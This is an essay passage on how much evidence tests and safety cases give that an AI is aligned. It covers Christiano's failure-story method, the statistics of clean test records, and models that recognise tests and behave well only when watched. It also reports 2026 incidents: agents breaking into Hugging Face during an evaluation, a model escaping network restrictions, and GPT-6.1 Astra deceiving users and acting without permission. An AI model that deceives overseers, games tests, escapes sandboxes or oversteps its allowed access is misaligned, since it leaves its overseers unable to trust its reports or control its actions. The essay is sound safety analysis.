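One algorithm trains an AI to predict what cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan that should get the best rating. Christiano imagined an AI that understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that secretly gathers resources and uses them to show the cameras false scenes that people would rate highly. He was not sure this would ever happen, but he rejected the algorithm because the story contradicted nothing he knew.

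A story about how an algorithm could fail may itself be wrong. Christiano considered another algorithm, which searches for a model of the world that people can understand, and imagined it finding one that simulated every atom. This was impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. But the algorithm could still find a cruder model that was too alien for people to understand, and that version of the story remained plausible.

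Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He expected the evidence for its safety to be, at best, convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a failure story, not a proof. If every algorithm failed, he hoped to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why the problem cannot be solved in the worst case.

An algorithm that survived this process would resemble a cryptographic conjecture that has survived attack. Christiano made a similar comparison, noting that early in modern cryptography, researchers told stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually settled on exact definitions. His test is in one way harder to pass than a cryptographic one, because a critic of an alignment algorithm needs only a plausible story of failure, even one that will probably never happen, whereas Castryck and Decru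 had to recover a secret key to break SIKE.

But anyone could run the attack on SIKE and see that it worked, while no program can check whether a story is plausible. Christiano regarded this imprecision as a big reason for doubt. A computer scientist can write down every point and connection of a network on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world. Very few people were looking for such stories, so a long period without finding one would be weaker evidence than a long period without finding a fast factoring algorithm. The search also covers only failures that somebody thinks of, whereas a reduction in cryptography covers attacks that nobody has imagined.

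His optimism rested partly on an intuition that egregious misalignment is an avoidable mistake. If opening a compressed file makes a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger, good programming could have prevented that, however compression works. One defender of his view pointed out that most possible bridges would fall down, but the ones engineers build rarely do. A critic answered that somebody has to be able to sketch a bridge that stands, and nobody can yet do this for AI. Another reader asked whether bridges hadn't often collapsed for thousands of years, until builders had exact models.

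### What a clean record of tests shows

Tests might reveal failures that nobody imagined, but rare failures need a great many of them. Suppose an AI fails on a fraction *p* of tasks, and a tester draws *n* tasks independently from the same population that the AI will meet in use. The chance that it passes them all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

An AI with failure rate *p* has about a 5% chance of passing all *n* tests when *pn* is ln 20, or about 3. If the AI passes every test, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Passing three thousand tests gives a limit of one in a thousand. A limit of one in a billion takes three billion tests, or about 95 years at one test per second. Even then, an AI that handled a billion requests a day could fail about once a day.

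Choosing test tasks that represent real use is harder than running enough of them. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that evaluations are most useful when their tasks match real use in kind and length. Suppose an AI passes 3,000 one-hour tests, which limits its failure rate to about 0.1% per hour. Its chance of failing during a 100-hour task could still be about 9.5%. That figure assumes that the later hours are like the first, which is false if the AI fails only after it has gathered enough passwords. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's guarantees for evaluations also depend on representative samples.

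An AI that recognises tests undermines the calculation more seriously. If it recognises 99% of them and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 1% are informative. Three billion tests then count as 30 million, and the limit rises from one in a billion to one in ten million. If it recognises them all, no number of tests gives any limit, because a single decision to behave well under observation would explain every result.

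Suppose the head of the waterworks initially thinks there is a 90% chance that her AI is safe, a 9% chance that it is careless, and a 1% chance that it is deceptive. A careless AI makes a serious mistake in one task in a thousand, and a deceptive one recognises every test and behaves well during it. After 10,000 clean tests she can almost rule out carelessness, because a careless AI had about one chance in 22,000 of passing them all. The probability of deception has risen slightly, to 1.1%, and would stay there even after ten billion more clean tests.

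The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. This is sensible, but it depends on measuring that recognition, which is easiest to see when a model mentions the test in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A model that noticed a test without mentioning it would seem less aware than it was.

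### What testing caught and missed in 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several of these problems in a model trained for long tasks, which took unwanted actions when employees used it. The evaluations OpenAI ran before giving employees access had missed these failures. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the incidents into new tests, and restored limited access after further training. OpenAI reports that improving the model's scores on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. This is good evidence that tests can help developers fix faults, at least once the faults have appeared.

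In July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says the incident showed why the company should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its largest planned run would wait while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI also expanded its monitoring system, which now inspects a model's internal activity for each word fragment the model produces and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the compute used by the activity being monitored.

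On 20 September a model in training reached the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control can limit the damage from a misaligned model, but only if somebody notices in time to give the order.

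Testing found alignment problems in GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release, which OpenAI then cancelled. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

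The tests were enough to reject this model without a formal definition of "aligned". A pass would have shown much less, because the faults they revealed were those the model had failed to hide, and a model better at deception might have scored well.

OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base, which makes it harder to interpret a test result if one of them passes. Suppose a test has a 95% chance of catching each deceptive model, independently of the others, and a developer keeps training new models until one passes. If all of them are deceptive, the chance that at least one of the first 20 passes is 64%. Developers can reduce this risk by holding back some tests and using them only once.

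OpenAI also stated in November that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During research, it therefore depends heavily on *sandboxes*, isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. As models gain wider access in deployment, OpenAI relies more on alignment. It then has to decide whether to trust a model based on evidence gathered largely under tighter restrictions.

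### Safety cases before training

Test results still need an argument, such as the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched for debate, to connect them to a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument for deploying a system in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before deployment, whenever a developer wants to continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not how a developer should justify deployment.

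The proposed procedure has something in common with Christiano's method. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague of the team that wrote the safety case must look for holes in it and write a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then read the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

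The dissent concerns one training run at one company, so it is easier to write than a story about every possible neural network. It is also weaker evidence when its author finds nothing, because the author is an employee with limited time whose employer wants the run to go ahead, whereas anyone in the world could attack SIKE.

Outside assessors may help. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by them. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims:

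- training did not reward subversion;
- thorough testing does not provoke it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

The claim about training is an informal analysis of the kind Christiano had in mind, because it concerns what the system was optimised for. The claims about testing and internal use are records of good behaviour, which are weak evidence unless the claim about detection is true. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace, its record would look clean whether or not it was doing so. The argument therefore depends most on the claim about detection, which is also the hardest to check because nobody has precisely defined "detectable" for reasoning that a model does not write down.

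Apollo will publish its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

### Deciding before there is a theorem

Kosoy's best argument against relying on such evidence, which she made to Petillo, is that a trend in measurements can hold for years and then break because a system has entered a new regime or developers have switched to a different kind of algorithm. Without a theory, nobody can predict the break. She compared AI with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. If scientists had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and warming, people could argue forever about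 what caused the warming and whether it would continue.

When something goes wrong, developers usually fix it, as OpenAI did after each incident in 2026. Kosoy expects this to work for ordinary faults, but it cannot work for a failure that kills everyone, because there is no next attempt. She also doesn't think people can wait for decisive evidence of danger, such as an AI that copies itself to other computers and manipulates its operators, because she expects such evidence to appear only when it is almost too late. The Hugging Face attack was roughly this sort of warning, and it came in time for OpenAI to respond, but the next one may not.

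The best argument for accepting evidence without a theorem or conjecture is that developers will go on building AI while theorists work. Someone who accepts only a theorem, or a conjecture as well supported as those in cryptography, can't tell a better system from a worse one in the meantime, and so can't influence which one people use. Test results changed OpenAI's decision about whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and no existing theorem could have guided that decision. Christiano also thought improvised methods had a much better chance than his critics believed of working long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely, perhaps by helping with alignment itself.

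Kosoy can answer that demanding a theorem doesn't mean standing aside, because people can also refuse to build the system. She told Petillo that laws to delay dangerous AI would provide more time, and that theory was the most important use of it. She also expected to have several decades. Many of her colleagues at MIRI expected far less time and turned from mathematics to policy. The less time there is, the more decisions people will have to make without a theorem, and the more they will need good evidence to persuade anyone to delay.

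Her 2017 demand is compatible with this, because she was describing what would count as solving alignment, and a company can have good reasons to cancel a release without having solved it. Tests and safety cases are strongest as grounds for refusing a release, because one clear failure is enough. Approving a release requires confidence that no serious failure remains, and no existing evidence provides that confidence for a system that might recognise when it is being tested.

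OpenAI has proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the standard for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI chose this focus because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
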